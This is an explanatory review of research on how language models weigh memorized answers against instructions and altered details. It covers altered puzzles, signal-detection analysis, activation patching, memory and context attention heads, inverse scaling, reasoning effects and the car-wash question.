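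Shojaee and colleagues originally kept the boat at three seats as they added pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs. A boat with two seats can carry at most three pairs across, a boat with three seats can carry at most five, and a boat with four or more seats can carry any number. The models had to give a list of moves for a program to check, so no answer for six or more pairs could pass. When a puzzle is deliberately impossible, like cpldcpu's version of the bridge with the slower walker, "it can't be done" has to count as the right answer.

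Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs from a revised version of their paper. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a fair reply for those models. But Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings, and it had little trouble with two-seat boats, which Shojaee and colleagues used for three pairs. It struggled most with five pairs and three seats.

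With four seats, Gemini could take even 100 pairs across, but this requires only a simple method. One pair ferries the others over, one pair at a time. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so nobody breaks the rule. For 100 pairs this takes 197 crossings, all following the same pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to a puzzle's difficulty, and a tester can't assume that changing a puzzle's length changes how hard it is.

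Having several people solve each item independently, without seeing the key, would catch many of these faults. It would also help to count familiar answers separately from other wrong ones. A model that answers 1/84 where the key has 1/36 shows no visible sign of using a memorized solution, so its error shouldn't count as a failure to override one.

### Detecting changes or suspecting them everywhere

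A model can also get altered puzzles right for a poor reason. If it has learned that famous-sounding puzzles in tests have usually been changed, it may reject the familiar answer whether or not the puzzle in front of it was altered. This would help on altered puzzles but cause mistakes on the originals.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint sounds or images, separates these two abilities. A hit is an altered puzzle that the model treats as altered. A false alarm is an original that it treats as altered. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the model tells the two apart:

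d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones. The formula assumes that the evidence for a change follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of puzzle.

Suppose model A treats 50% of altered puzzles and 5% of originals as altered. Its d′ is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. Model B treats 90% of altered puzzles and 30% of originals as altered, so its d′ is 1.282 − (−0.524) = 1.81. On a test with only altered puzzles, B would score 40 points higher than A, although it is only slightly better at telling altered puzzles from originals. If B had the same d′ but treated only 5% of originals as altered, it would correctly identify about 56% of altered puzzles. About 34 of the 40 points therefore come from B's greater tendency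 to treat any puzzle as altered.

Which model is more useful depends on how common altered puzzles are. If 10 of 1,000 puzzles are altered, A would miss 5 of them and have about 50 false alarms, while B would miss 1 and have 297. B makes fewer mistakes overall than A only if more than about 38% of the puzzles are altered.

Each altered riddle in the study by Fascendini and colleagues has an original, which allows a rough calculation of d′ from real data. The alteration removes the trick, so a literal answer can count as a hit on an altered riddle and a false alarm on an original. The d′ values below come from the published percentages of inventive answers.

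| | Literal answers to altered riddles | Literal answers to originals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 2.4% | 3.8 |
| People | 88.4% | 36.7% | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 15.8% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.2% | 2.3% | 1.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama have similar sensitivity (d′) to the difference between original and altered riddles. Opus scores far worse on the altered ones because it leans much more strongly towards trick answers, which also helps it with the originals. Gemini is better at telling the two apart. Much of people's success on the altered riddles seems to come from a preference for literal answers, since their d′ is close to Llama's. These figures are approximate because the estimates for individual models have wide margins of error and a few of the originals have literal answers. People who had never heard a riddle may also have answered the original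 literally just because they couldn't find the trick.

Unaltered items are also useful for judging remedies, because a remedy that improves accuracy on altered items can reduce it on the originals. Jang and colleagues tried cutting Qwen3 32B's reasoning short. The tightest limit raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%, probably because many of them need long calculations. The best of the hints about typos would have looked worse than this limit in a test with only altered problems, where it raised accuracy to 43%, but accuracy on the originals was 76%, slightly higher than before.

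## How memory and instruction compete inside a model

A language model can give the right answer even when the familiar one competes with it, much as people in the Stroop task name the right ink colour but take longer when the word spells a different colour. The margin between the two answers' probabilities can reveal this competition.

### A Stroop-style test with redefined words

In Wang's experiment, the prompt includes a document glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest". The model has to complete "a word related to 'doctor' is" using only the glossary, so the required answer is "forest", while the familiar one is "hospital". A matched prompt gives the same definition to a word with no strong associations, such as "class", and asks about that word instead. The two candidate answers are the same for both prompts, so a general preference for one of them affects both.

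The margin here compares "forest" with "hospital", and interference is how much of it the familiar word costs:

interference = margin with the neutral word − margin with the familiar word

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the margin was 16.78 nats with "class" and 8.03 with "doctor", so the interference was 8.75. The old meaning of "doctor" removed more than half of the margin, but an ordinary test would still count the result as a success, because the model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". With "class", the ratio was about 19 million.

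Most items showed much less interference than this one. Wang wrote 176 redefinitions, worded each in four ways, and tested 11 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (weights). For each item, Wang averaged the neutral margin over six neutral words. Mean interference was positive in every model, ranging from 1.31 to 2.71 nats. The table shows the averages for the four kinds of redefinition, and its last column gives the increase in interference per extra nat of prior.

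| Kind of redefinition | Example | Familiar answer | Interference (nats) | Extra interference per nat of prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 0.03 |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 0.20 |
| Another sense or a name | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 0.15 |
| Technical term | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 0.19 |

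For opposites, interference was positive in only 70% of cases, and one model did slightly better on average with the familiar words than with the neutral ones. Interference also varied with the prompt's wording. It averaged 3.15 nats when the prompt introduced the definition as the rule of a game, and 1.75 nats when the definition came from a technical document.

The required answer always appears in the definition, so a model can get it right by copying "forest" from the prompt. Answering "tree" would be better evidence that the model had applied the new meaning, but the experiment only compares "forest" with "hospital".

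### How much of the prior survives a definition

A simple formula defines the margin as the push from the instruction minus the pull of the prior, so each extra nat of prior lowers the margin by one nat. Wang's results allow a rough check of this. Wang measured each item's prior by leaving out the definition and comparing the probabilities of "hospital" and "forest" after "a word related to doctor is".

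Across all items and models, each extra nat of preference for the familiar answer came with only 0.086 nats more interference. After Wang controlled for factors like word frequency, wording and model size, the figure was 0.114. So if one item's prior is 10 nats stronger than another's, it loses about 1 extra nat of margin.

Judging from the slopes, a definition seems to cancel most of the prior, perhaps around nine-tenths of it, though Wang didn't test this directly. The inference fits the network of Cohen and colleagues, where a task signal changes how responsive each pathway is, better than it fits a formula that simply adds instruction and habit.

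But the slope may be misleadingly low. Part of the measured prior is a general preference for the more common word, which also affects the neutral prompt and so cancels out of the interference. If this preference accounted for half of the variation in the prior, simple addition would produce a slope of about 0.5 instead of 1. That is still well above 0.1, but it makes "nine-tenths" a loose estimate. The slope is also an average over different kinds of item. Nearly half were opposites, whose slope was indistinguishable from zero, while the other three kinds had slopes of 0.15 to 0.20.

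A strong prior can still change the answer when the margin is already small. The priors in this experiment varied by more than 20 nats, which at the lower slope corresponds to about 1.7 nats of interference.

### Restoring the lost margin

Wang also investigated which parts of the model's processing could restore the lost margin. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and updates them in a series of layers. Information also moves between tokens, so the activations for "forest" can reflect the word it defines. In activation patching, a researcher saves some activations while the model processes one prompt and inserts them while it processes another. If the answer changes, the inserted activations carry information that affects it.

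This part of the study used only opposites. One prompt states that "small" means "big" in a game and asks for a synonym of "small". The required answer is "big", and the familiar one is "tiny". The matched prompt replaces "small" with a neutral word. Wang copied activations from the neutral prompt into the other one at up to three positions:

- the defined word, "small"
- its new meaning, "big"
- "small" again, where it appears in the question

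The measure of success is the share of the lost margin that a patch restores:

recovery = (patched margin − unpatched margin) / (neutral margin − unpatched margin)

Suppose the margin is 6 nats with the neutral word and 4 with "small". A patch that raises it from 4 to 5.5 has a recovery of 0.75, because it restores 1.5 of the 2 nats lost. A recovery of 1 means the patch restored the full margin, and a negative recovery means it reduced the margin further.

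Patching all three positions recovered an average of 0.92 to 1.06 in the five models tested. The best pair, always the two occurrences of the defined word, recovered 0.59 to 0.89 at the same layer.

The high recovery is partly expected, because the two prompts differ only in the defined word. Patching both of its occurrences in an early layer is almost the same as replacing "small" with the neutral word. The result for "big" is more informative. That word is the same in both prompts, but patching its activations still added 0.11 to 0.36 to the recovery, so they must differ depending on which word "big" defines.

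Wang then kept the patches for the defined word but took the activations for its new meaning from a different item. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model. In every model, the average margin was lower than with no patch.

The scores a model gives the two answers before converting them into probabilities help explain why. In the untuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the full patch lowered the familiar answer's score by 3.72 and raised the required answer's by 0.17, so the required answer's margin over the familiar one grew by 3.89. With activations from another item, the familiar answer's score fell further, by 6.02, but the margin shrank by about 2 because the required answer's score fell by 8.04.

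The other item usually had a different new meaning, though, such as "cold" instead of "big". Inserting its activations may be like telling the model that "small" means "cold", which would naturally make "big" a less likely answer. Wang acknowledges that a fairer test would take the activations from another definition that also uses "big".

The patching results cover only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and at most 32 items per model, all of which Wang selected because they showed interference. Opposites were also the only kind of redefinition where a stronger prior didn't clearly predict more interference, so the patching doesn't explain why stronger priors reduced the margin more in the other three kinds.

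### Attention heads for memory and for context

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head gives different weights to the earlier tokens and passes on information from them. A small model has a hundred or so heads, and larger ones have over a thousand. Several earlier studies looked for heads that favour either the memorized answer or the one in the prompt.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. They paired every country with every wrong capital, making 62,992 prompts. Models gave the memorized capital more often for countries that appear more often in training text, as one would expect if repetition strengthens the memorized answer.

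One of the 384 attention heads in Pythia 1.4B, an open research model, strongly favoured memorized capitals. Multiplying its output by −0.7, which reverses and weakens it, raised the share of answers that used the city in the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut the share that used the memorized capital from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%.

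This head mainly promoted geographical words, and the same change failed on a broader set of facts, so it isn't a general switch between memory and prompt.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts that resemble the Redefine task, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, scored the true answer above the false one only 4% of the time. Two attention heads accounted for most of the push towards the true answer, mainly by lowering the score of the false answer ("Google") rather than raising that of the true one ("Apple"). When the researchers multiplied the weight these heads gave to the false answer by five, the share of true answers rose to about 50%.

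These heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether the copied word is true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by putting the true answer in the prompt instead of a false one. Strengthening the heads made GPT-2 less likely to give the true answer. Its accuracy fell below 90% with a multiplier of five and below 70% with ten.

Campregher and colleagues also found that in 62% of GPT-2's items, the true answer was part of the subject's name, as "Apple" is in "Apple A5". With a multiplier of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer for 71% of these items and 23% of the rest. Much of what looked like recall may therefore have been copying from the subject's name in the prompt.

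In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) named the two kinds of component "memory heads" and "context heads" and found them in the later layers. Disabling selected context heads in eight models raised the average share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on questions about capitals. Disabling memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

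Later work complicated this division. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) identified four influential heads in Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. When the prompt contained one false sentence, disabling any of the four made the model more likely to repeat the false answer. When a longer passage supported the false claim, disabling two of them made the model less likely to repeat it.

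The effects of disabling several heads weren't additive. With the longer passages, disabling the most effective head raised the probability of the memorized answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Disabling the top three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Disabling one head can change what another does, because each head works on the output of earlier layers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reasonably concludes that changing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

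Estimates of how many heads matter depend on the kind of conflict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies models that have learned contradictory facts, so the conflict is within memory. Patching a handful of heads was not enough to control the answer, while patching 30 heads from different layers worked better than patching any whole layer. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images, where the image can conflict with what is usually true. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads clearly affected whether the model followed the image or its prior knowledge. Disabling the heads that promoted prior knowledge changed 68 to 96% of the answers based on that knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those based on the image. These findings are compatible, since 3% of the heads in a 1,000-head model is 30 heads.

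Instruction tuning seems to leave most of the influential attention heads in place. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their tuned versions. In each pair, eight or nine of the ten most influential heads were the same. Suppressing five context heads made the untuned models repeat a false sentence 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing five random heads from the later layers had little effect.

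The tuned models accepted a one-sentence falsehood less often than the untuned ones, 22 to 37% of the time compared with 65 to 87%. But when the same claim came in a longer passage with made-up evidence, they accepted it at least 88% of the time. Neither result is clearly a success or a failure at following instructions, because a false sentence about a capital isn't an instruction. A model that ignores it and answers "Warsaw" may be doing what the user wants.

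The correct response is clearer in Memo Trap, and Li and colleagues tried their method on it. They run the model normally, save the outputs of a few selected heads, then run it again with scaled versions of those outputs added. Accuracy on the proverb endings rose from 26.5% to 74.6% for Gemma 2B, from 26.6% to 77.1% for Llama 2 and from 24.5% to 75.4% for Llama 3. A different prompt made almost no difference to accuracy.

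These models could therefore produce the required ending without further training once the balance between their heads had changed. But the required word is also in the prompt, so the method may just have made them copy more. The test sets for this part of the study didn't include ordinary proverbs, which would have shown whether the models could still finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with "fonder" when the prompt didn't rule it out.

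### Robots that repeat their training tasks

Some models that control robots also represent an instruction without following it. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that take an instruction in words and predict both the robot's movements and the video frames that should follow. When they gave one such model, OpenWAM, a new instruction in simulated scenes from its training, it followed the instruction 5.1% of the time and carried out the original training task 80.9% of the time.

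Earlier research found that such models represent the object named in the instruction even when they reach for a different one. Ji and colleagues suspected that the instruction influences the model's behaviour, but too weakly to override the habit.

To measure its strength, they showed the model the same scene with two different instructions. Suppose there is a red cup and a green cup. Let D₁ be the activations for the red cup minus those for the green cup when the instruction names the red one, and D₂ the same difference when it names the green one. The cups' appearance and the model's habits contribute equally to D₁ and D₂, while the instruction's contribution changes sign. This gives:

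instruction signal = (D₁ − D₂) / 2

everything else = (D₁ + D₂) / 2

In one layer of OpenWAM, the average instruction signal had a size of 3.4, compared with 26.1 for everything else. On tasks that involve picking up an object, Ji and colleagues added 32 times the instruction signal to the activations for the named object, and success rose from 3.8% to 53.0% without retraining. They also tried to move the signal associated with the habit from the usual object to the named one, and success rose to 50.8%.

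The first result is better evidence for their explanation. "Everything else" includes the objects' appearance as well as the habit, so the second intervention may have worked by making the named object's activations resemble those of the usual object. The first result has a weakness too, because a multiplier of 32 takes the activations far outside their normal range. Still, the improvement is hard to explain if the model's later layers couldn't use the instruction signal at all.

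Ji and colleagues also trained the models further to mark the named object in an image. In OpenWAM, this increased the instruction signal from 3.4 to 14.1 and reduced everything else from 26.1 to 22.9. The signal kept nearly the same direction, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing signal rather than created a new one. OpenWAM's success on the full set of new instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Two other models improved from 23.5% to 74.6% and from 12.3% to 29.8%.

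They then tested the three models on a real robot. The robot's training had shown it pressing only a red button, and the new instructions named a green or a blue one. Before the extra training, two models failed all ten trials and the third succeeded in four. Afterwards, all three succeeded every time.

### From single words to whole puzzles

None of these experiments used a complete altered puzzle. The language-model experiments mostly measured a choice between two short answers, and the required answer was often a word in the prompt. In an altered river crossing, the answer, "one crossing," may not appear in the prompt. The model has to work it out from the size of the boat and the list of passengers, and it can make a mistake even if the famous solution has no influence on it.

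The competition can also change as a model writes a long answer. Once the model has written that the farmer takes the goat across and returns alone, part of the famous solution is in the text it is continuing. Attention heads that copy from the context might then strengthen the familiar answer instead of weakening it. This could help explain why Jang and colleagues found that unsuccessful reasoning tended to move towards the original solution. It remains a guess, because the studies of attention heads didn't follow models through long solutions.

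Researchers could apply these methods more directly to puzzles with short answers. In the chameleon puzzle used by Malek and colleagues, changing 13 purple chameleons to 15 changes the answer from "no" to "yes". A version with the same numbers but about football fans could serve as the neutral prompt. The difference between the margins for the chameleon and football versions would measure the interference from the famous wording.

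Researchers could then use patching to test whether the changed number affects the answer. They would insert the activations for "15" into the prompt that has 13 chameleons and see how far the margin moves towards "yes". If it moved much less than in the version about fans, that would suggest the famous wording weakens the effect of the changed detail. But the model would have to solve the puzzle without writing out any steps, which may be too hard for the small models in most of these studies.

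## Effects of scale, instruction tuning, examples and reasoning

### Larger models

On many of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, accuracy was still falling at the largest models the organizers tested. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven winning tasks on four sizes of Google's PaLM, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, with accuracy falling as the models grew, while accuracy on one rose throughout. On the other six, accuracy fell and then rose, a pattern called U-shaped scaling.

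The table gives the percentage of items on which each model preferred the required answer.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Performance on Memo Trap and Resisting Correction fell and then rose as models grew, but on both tasks the largest model still did worse than the smallest. PaLM 540B chose the familiar ending on about 60% of the Memo Trap items. Performance on Redefine fell with each increase in model size.

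Wei and colleagues offer an explanation they call speculative. Each task combines a true task, such as ending a quotation as instructed, with a distractor task, such as reciting the original. A small model can do neither, so it scores near 50%. A medium-sized model can do the distractor task but can't yet ignore it, so its score falls. A large model can ignore the distractor and do the true task.

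This account fits Memo Trap fairly well, but the smallest model's other scores are harder to explain. PaLM 1B chose the odd word on 92.6% of the Resisting Correction items, so it could already do the true task, or at least something that produces the same answers. It could also already do the distractor task in Pattern Match Suppression, where it continued the pattern about 95% of the time.

A U-shape can also appear without a new ability to ignore distractions. The pull of a proverb has a natural limit, because training doesn't favor making "fonder" more probable than it is in real text. The push from the instruction may keep growing after the pull has reached that limit. In the earlier example of a small and a large model, the margin fell from +0.5 nats to −2. If a still larger model had a push of 6 and a pull of 5.5, its margin would be back at +0.5. Wei and colleagues didn't measure the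 push and the pull separately.

Performance on Redefine may have kept falling because its distractor task takes some skill. Some items tell the model to treat "5 + 15" as text instead of a sum and ask for its first digit. The right answer is 5, but the habitual answer is 2, the first digit of 20. A small model that can't add may copy the 5. As models get better at arithmetic, they become more likely to work out the sum and answer 2.

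### More training text

The PaLM models differed in the amount of training data as well as in size. The smallest was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion. The drop on Memo Trap from 54.6% to 33.5% could therefore come from more repetitions of the proverbs in the training data rather than from more parameters.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, separated the effects of model size and amount of training data using Pythia, a series of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested each model at eight points during training, which used the same 300 billion tokens for all eight models.

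On Memo Trap, accuracy fell as models got larger and as training went on, and it fell faster during training in the larger models. One would expect this if larger models memorize more from the same text. The statistical test treats each model's eight scores as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, but the effects on Memo Trap were very large.

Performance on Pattern Match Suppression, which doesn't depend on memorized texts, declined in the same way, so training also seems to strengthen the general habit of continuing patterns.

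Results on the other two tasks were less consistent. On Redefine, accuracy appeared to fall during training only in the two largest models. On Resisting Correction, accuracy mostly rose with size and training, but the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training after being among the best. A model can therefore get worse at overriding a habit while it improves at most other things. Pythia's largest model is much smaller than PaLM 62B, though, so these results don't show whether more training text would eventually produce an upturn too.

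### Diagnoses that should change

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested large models from 2025 on medical diagnosis and found little sign that scale had made them good at dropping a familiar answer when the evidence changed. The test uses 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first description in each pair is a typical case. The second keeps most of the details but replaces the symptoms that distinguish the disease from a similar one, so the right diagnosis changes.

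The main measure is the bias trap rate, which is the share of pairs in which a model gave the altered case the same diagnosis as the typical case, counting only pairs whose typical case it diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Typical case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 44.1% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.5% | 11.4% | 43.3% |
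| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn stronger priors, which make them more likely to overlook contrary evidence, but the table doesn't really support this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have high bias trap rates, but their developers haven't published their sizes. Within the Qwen3 series, the smallest model was the most likely to keep the old diagnosis. In Lingshu, a series of medical models, the bias trap rate rose with size, from 36.7% with 7 billion parameters to 54.2% with 32 billion.

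A lower bias trap rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct diagnoses. When the three Qwen3 models got the typical case in a pair right, they diagnosed the altered case correctly 26%, 29% and 28% of the time, from smallest to largest. The 32B model kept the old diagnosis less often than the 14B model, but it mostly switched to a third disease rather than the correct one.

The measure is also skewed towards finding a bias. Chen and colleagues chose patients for whom the two diseases were almost equally probable. A model that leans towards the first disease will tend to get the typical case right and the altered one wrong. One that leans towards the second will probably get the typical case wrong, and the pair is then left out of the calculation.

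Models got about half of the typical cases wrong, so many of their errors on the altered ones could come from weak medical knowledge. But a pair entered the test only if at least two of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the altered case pointed to the new disease. So for every pair, GPT-5 or Gemini had accepted the right answer when it was offered, though confirming a diagnosis is easier than finding it.

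Chen and colleagues also built a system around Qwen3 32B that looks up distinguishing symptoms, checks which expected ones are missing and consults solved cases from a separate training set. The system raised accuracy on the typical cases from 40% to 69%, but among pairs whose typical case was diagnosed correctly, accuracy on the altered case rose only from 29% to 35%. The system therefore improved diagnosis in general much more than the ability to change a diagnosis.

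### Instruction tuning and examples

The PaLM models in these tests were text predictors without instruction tuning. Tuning should make instructions influence a model more, but it can also add new habits. In the original prize results, tuned models were more likely to correct errors they were supposed to copy, though tuning may have helped some models break a pattern. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to have one general effect on a model's ability to override a habitual answer.

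An example in the prompt can have part of the same effect without changing the model. Wei and colleagues placed a solved item before each question. In one version they drew a different item at random each time, and in another they used the same handwritten item throughout. In a third, known as chain-of-thought prompting, they added a few sentences of reasoning before the handwritten item's answer to encourage the model to write out its own reasoning. The table shows the results for PaLM 540B.

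| Task | No added example | Random example | Fixed example | Fixed example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | 40.2% | 57.8% | 65.9% | 82.5% |
| Resisting Correction | 82.7% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Redefine | 44.1% | 69.1% | 65.3% | 71.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 0.1% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 52.2% |

One example was enough to bring accuracy on Resisting Correction close to 100%. The ordinary prompt already shows sentences copied exactly, but those sentences contain no errors. The added example shows an error being copied, which makes it clear that "exactly" includes errors.

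On Redefine, including an example in the prompt stopped accuracy from falling as models got larger. Every PaLM model scored between 64% and 70% with either kind of example. Adding reasoning raised the largest model's accuracy by another 6 points and did not change the accuracy of the smaller ones.

Results on Pattern Match Suppression depended heavily on the choice of example. Random examples helped the largest model somewhat, while the fixed example made no difference until it included reasoning. That reasoning reveals the idea behind the task, because it explains that the obvious next symbol would be predictable and therefore wrong. With this help, PaLM 8B got 87.1% right, far more than the largest model.

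On Memo Trap, reasoning helped every model except the smallest. PaLM 8B rose from 53.1% with the fixed example to 77.1% with reasoning, and PaLM 62B rose from 69.7% to 90.4%, again scoring higher than the largest model.

The scores with and without reasoning aren't fully comparable. Without reasoning, the models only had to choose between two answers, whereas with reasoning they had to write the answer themselves, and a program checked it for an exact match. PaLM 1B's score of 4.5% on Memo Trap therefore probably means that it couldn't produce a usable answer, not that it nearly always recited the proverb. The larger models' gains are also more impressive, because guessing would have scored almost nothing.

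Another possible explanation for the gains is that an example teaches a model to avoid the familiar answer, whatever the instruction says, because that answer is always wrong in all four tasks.

### Reasoning as a check or a rehearsal

Written reasoning can help or hinder a model in overriding a habitual answer. The model may pick out a changed detail and restate it, which adds the detail to the text that the model continues. But it may instead write out the memorized solution, which makes the familiar answer more likely.

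Suppose that reasoning that restates the change gives a margin of +2, or an 88% probability of the required answer, and reasoning that recites the original gives a margin of −4, or 2%. A model with a margin of −1 without reasoning would be right 27% of the time, so reasoning helps it if the reasoning restates the change more than about 29% of the time. A model with a margin of +1 is already right 73% of the time, so its reasoning has to restate the change more than about 83% of the time to help. Reasoning can therefore more easily lower a model's accuracy when its immediate answers are already good.

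Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested whether longer reasoning helps. They told Claude Sonnet 4 how many tokens of reasoning to use, and set OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to low, medium or high effort. The table shows how accuracy on three prize tasks changed as the models reasoned for longer.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | Fell when reasoning was switched on, then stayed level | Rose | Rose |
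| Redefine | Rose | Roughly level | Roughly level |
| Resisting Correction | Rose | Rose | Rose |

Longer reasoning therefore mostly helped or made little difference. The exception, Claude's drop on Memo Trap, came from turning reasoning on rather than from making it longer. Users can't turn reasoning off in the OpenAI models, so the experiment couldn't have detected a similar drop in them.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when Gema and colleagues asked them to reason more about trivial questions disguised as famous paradoxes. One question imitated the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that in a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. It described "a room of n people", gave the chance that two of them share a birthday, and asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often began by remarking that the problem resembled the birthday paradox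 and then tried to apply the paradox's complicated solution.

The difference may arise because Memo Trap prompts include a clear instruction that a model can return to as it reasons, while the birthday question and most altered puzzles do not. The lack of such an instruction may be why thinking made three of four models worse on the puzzles in ReasoningTrap.

Gema and colleagues also inserted unrelated mathematical puzzles into the disguised questions. This tended to make the models more accurate, especially o3, presumably because the paradox became harder to recognize. That is evidence that recognizing the paradox caused errors. But a prompt full of irrelevant mathematics also looks more like a trick question, which may have encouraged the models to read the last sentence literally.

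### The first word of the reasoning

The first word of a model's reasoning can affect whether it checks its work. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that had learned to reason from the output of larger DeepSeek models in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*. When the researchers made the reasoning begin with "Okay", the models wrote much longer answers and often went back over earlier steps. Other openings, such as "To", led to short answers without checks.

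One test uses arithmetic in base 7, where the familiar answer is the ordinary base-10 sum. For example, one question asks for 66 + 50, and the familiar answer is 116. In base 7, 66 stands for 6 × 7 + 6 = 48, and 50 stands for 5 × 7 = 35. The sum is 83, or 1 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 6, so the correct answer in base 7 is 146.

Answering a base-7 addition problem without a required opening, a model with 8 billion parameters correctly worked out that 6 + 5 leaves a 4 and carries a 1, but then gave the wrong answer, 116. When it had to start with "Okay", it added the numbers by converting them to base 10 and got 146, then added them directly in base 7 and got the same result. Across such questions, openings that led to more checking improved performance by up to 60%.

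The same openings made answers worse on questions about capital cities. When its reasoning about the capital of Greece began with "The", a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered "Athens". When the reasoning began with "Okay", the model recalled Athens, wavered, and answered "Thessaloniki". In both examples, extra reasoning moved the models away from the familiar answer, which helped only when that answer was wrong.

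### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 creates a similar conflict, though it isn't an altered version of a famous puzzle. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, and only five of the 53 models in a later test answered correctly every time.

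The familiar answer here comes from the general advice to walk short distances, rather than from a memorized text. The prompt states the goal, but the model must infer that the goal requires taking the car.

Li and colleagues measured the competition in seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. At 100 metres, six of the seven favoured walking to the car wash, by an average of 2.2 to 13.8 nats depending on the model. Those six switched to driving only at some distance between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

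At any given distance, the models favoured driving more for the car wash than for the coffee shop, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 nats, so the need to bring the car had some effect. But the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both destinations. If the models had fully applied the requirement, distance wouldn't have affected their answers for the car wash, because the car has to be there to be washed.

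This resembles the simple push-and-pull formula. The car adds a roughly constant push towards driving, and the short distance adds a pull towards walking. The fit is only approximate, because Li and colleagues compare the two curves mainly by correlation, and two curves can correlate perfectly even if one is half as steep. The requirement might therefore also have weakened the effect of distance somewhat.

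The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, although it did take distance into account. It favoured walking by only 0.9 nats even for coffee 10 metres away, so a shift of about 2.5 nats towards driving was enough to reverse its preference. A model with the same shift but a stronger preference for walking would have failed.

### Prompts that help with the car wash

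Stating the goal before answering can greatly improve accuracy. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no other instructions, the model was never right. Adding details about the user, including the car and where it was parked, raised the score to 30%. Telling the model instead to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result raised it to 85%, and doing both raised it to 95%.

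Whether the model answers before or after reasoning also seems to matter. In the follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Jo gave the same four-step instruction to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials. When the instruction was placed inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching app, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The app's prompt also told the model to "lead with specifics". In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the four steps and concluded that the user had to drive.

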